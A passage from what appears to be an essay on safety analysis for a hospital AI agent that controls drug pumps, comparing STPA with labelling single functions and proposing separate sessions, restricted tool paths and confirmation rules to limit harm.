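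STPA does cover timing, and the amount of work depends on the number of commands, not the number of chains. The hospital agent gives four commands: it writes an order, changes a rate, sends an alert and saves a letter. Each can be unsafe in four ways, so the engineer starts with 16 cases, before considering the doctors, nurses, pharmacists and reviewing model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses language models to draft such analyses. It listed between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, and each needs an explanation and a rule to prevent it. Tetteh and colleagues regard the work the method requires as the main obstacle to its wider use. Language models can reduce that work, but they can also cite standards that don't exist or write rules too vague to test.

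Labelling single functions takes much less work than classifying whole chains. An engineer could label the six functions in an afternoon, and a hospital manager could read the result in a minute. Existing standards also use these labels to set the level of rigour. But the labels miss harms that arise through a chain of calls, such as the path from a misread weight to an overdose when an agent controls pumps. If an agent only books rooms, no chain ends in serious harm, and an engineer can stop after confirming that.

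The arrows are also a problem in an agent built on a language model, because its functions share the text the model has read unless the hospital separates them. Without that separation, there is strictly an arrow from each function to every later one, so all six would inherit F4's label. The engineer would then have the same six critical functions as under the harm-first view.

### Limiting the paths an agent can take

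The hospital can avoid that result by allowing only the paths it needs. It could run letters, alerts and dosing in three separate sessions, each with its own tools and no shared text. Software outside the agent would then permit only the five arrows in the original drawing, out of a possible 30. That leaves four complete paths from F1: through F2 to F3, through F2 to F4, directly to F5, and directly to F6. An engineer can examine each one in full, including the order and timing of its steps.

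The labels would then differ again. F6 could no longer influence a pump, so a planned and tested check on letters would be enough to classify it as safety-related. The hospital could add a new tool to the letter-writing session without reopening the analysis of the pumps, as long as the tool could not write anything the dosing session reads.

The four kinds of rule in Doshi and colleagues' scheme suit this arrangement. A blocklist would keep old discharge letters out of the dosing session. A mustlist would require a message to the nurse after every change of rate. An allowlist would let the agent read laboratory results freely. A confirmation rule would require a nurse to approve any rate that differed from the last one by more than a set amount. Nurses are less likely to approve changes without looking if only a few need confirmation.

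In return, the hospital gives up some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful. If a doctor asked the agent to sort out an unusual drug interaction, the necessary combination of tools might be blocked, and the doctor would have to do the work by hand. Staff would press for exceptions, and each exception would add an arrow. Doshi and colleagues recommend agents built for one task because nobody can write precise safety requirements for an agent that might do anything. They add that some high-stakes settings may call for very limited autonomy, or for no agent.

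Blocking some paths also doesn't make the remaining ones safe. The hospital can't block the path from F1 through F2 to F4 if it wants the agent to set pumps by weight, so that path still needs the independent weight check.
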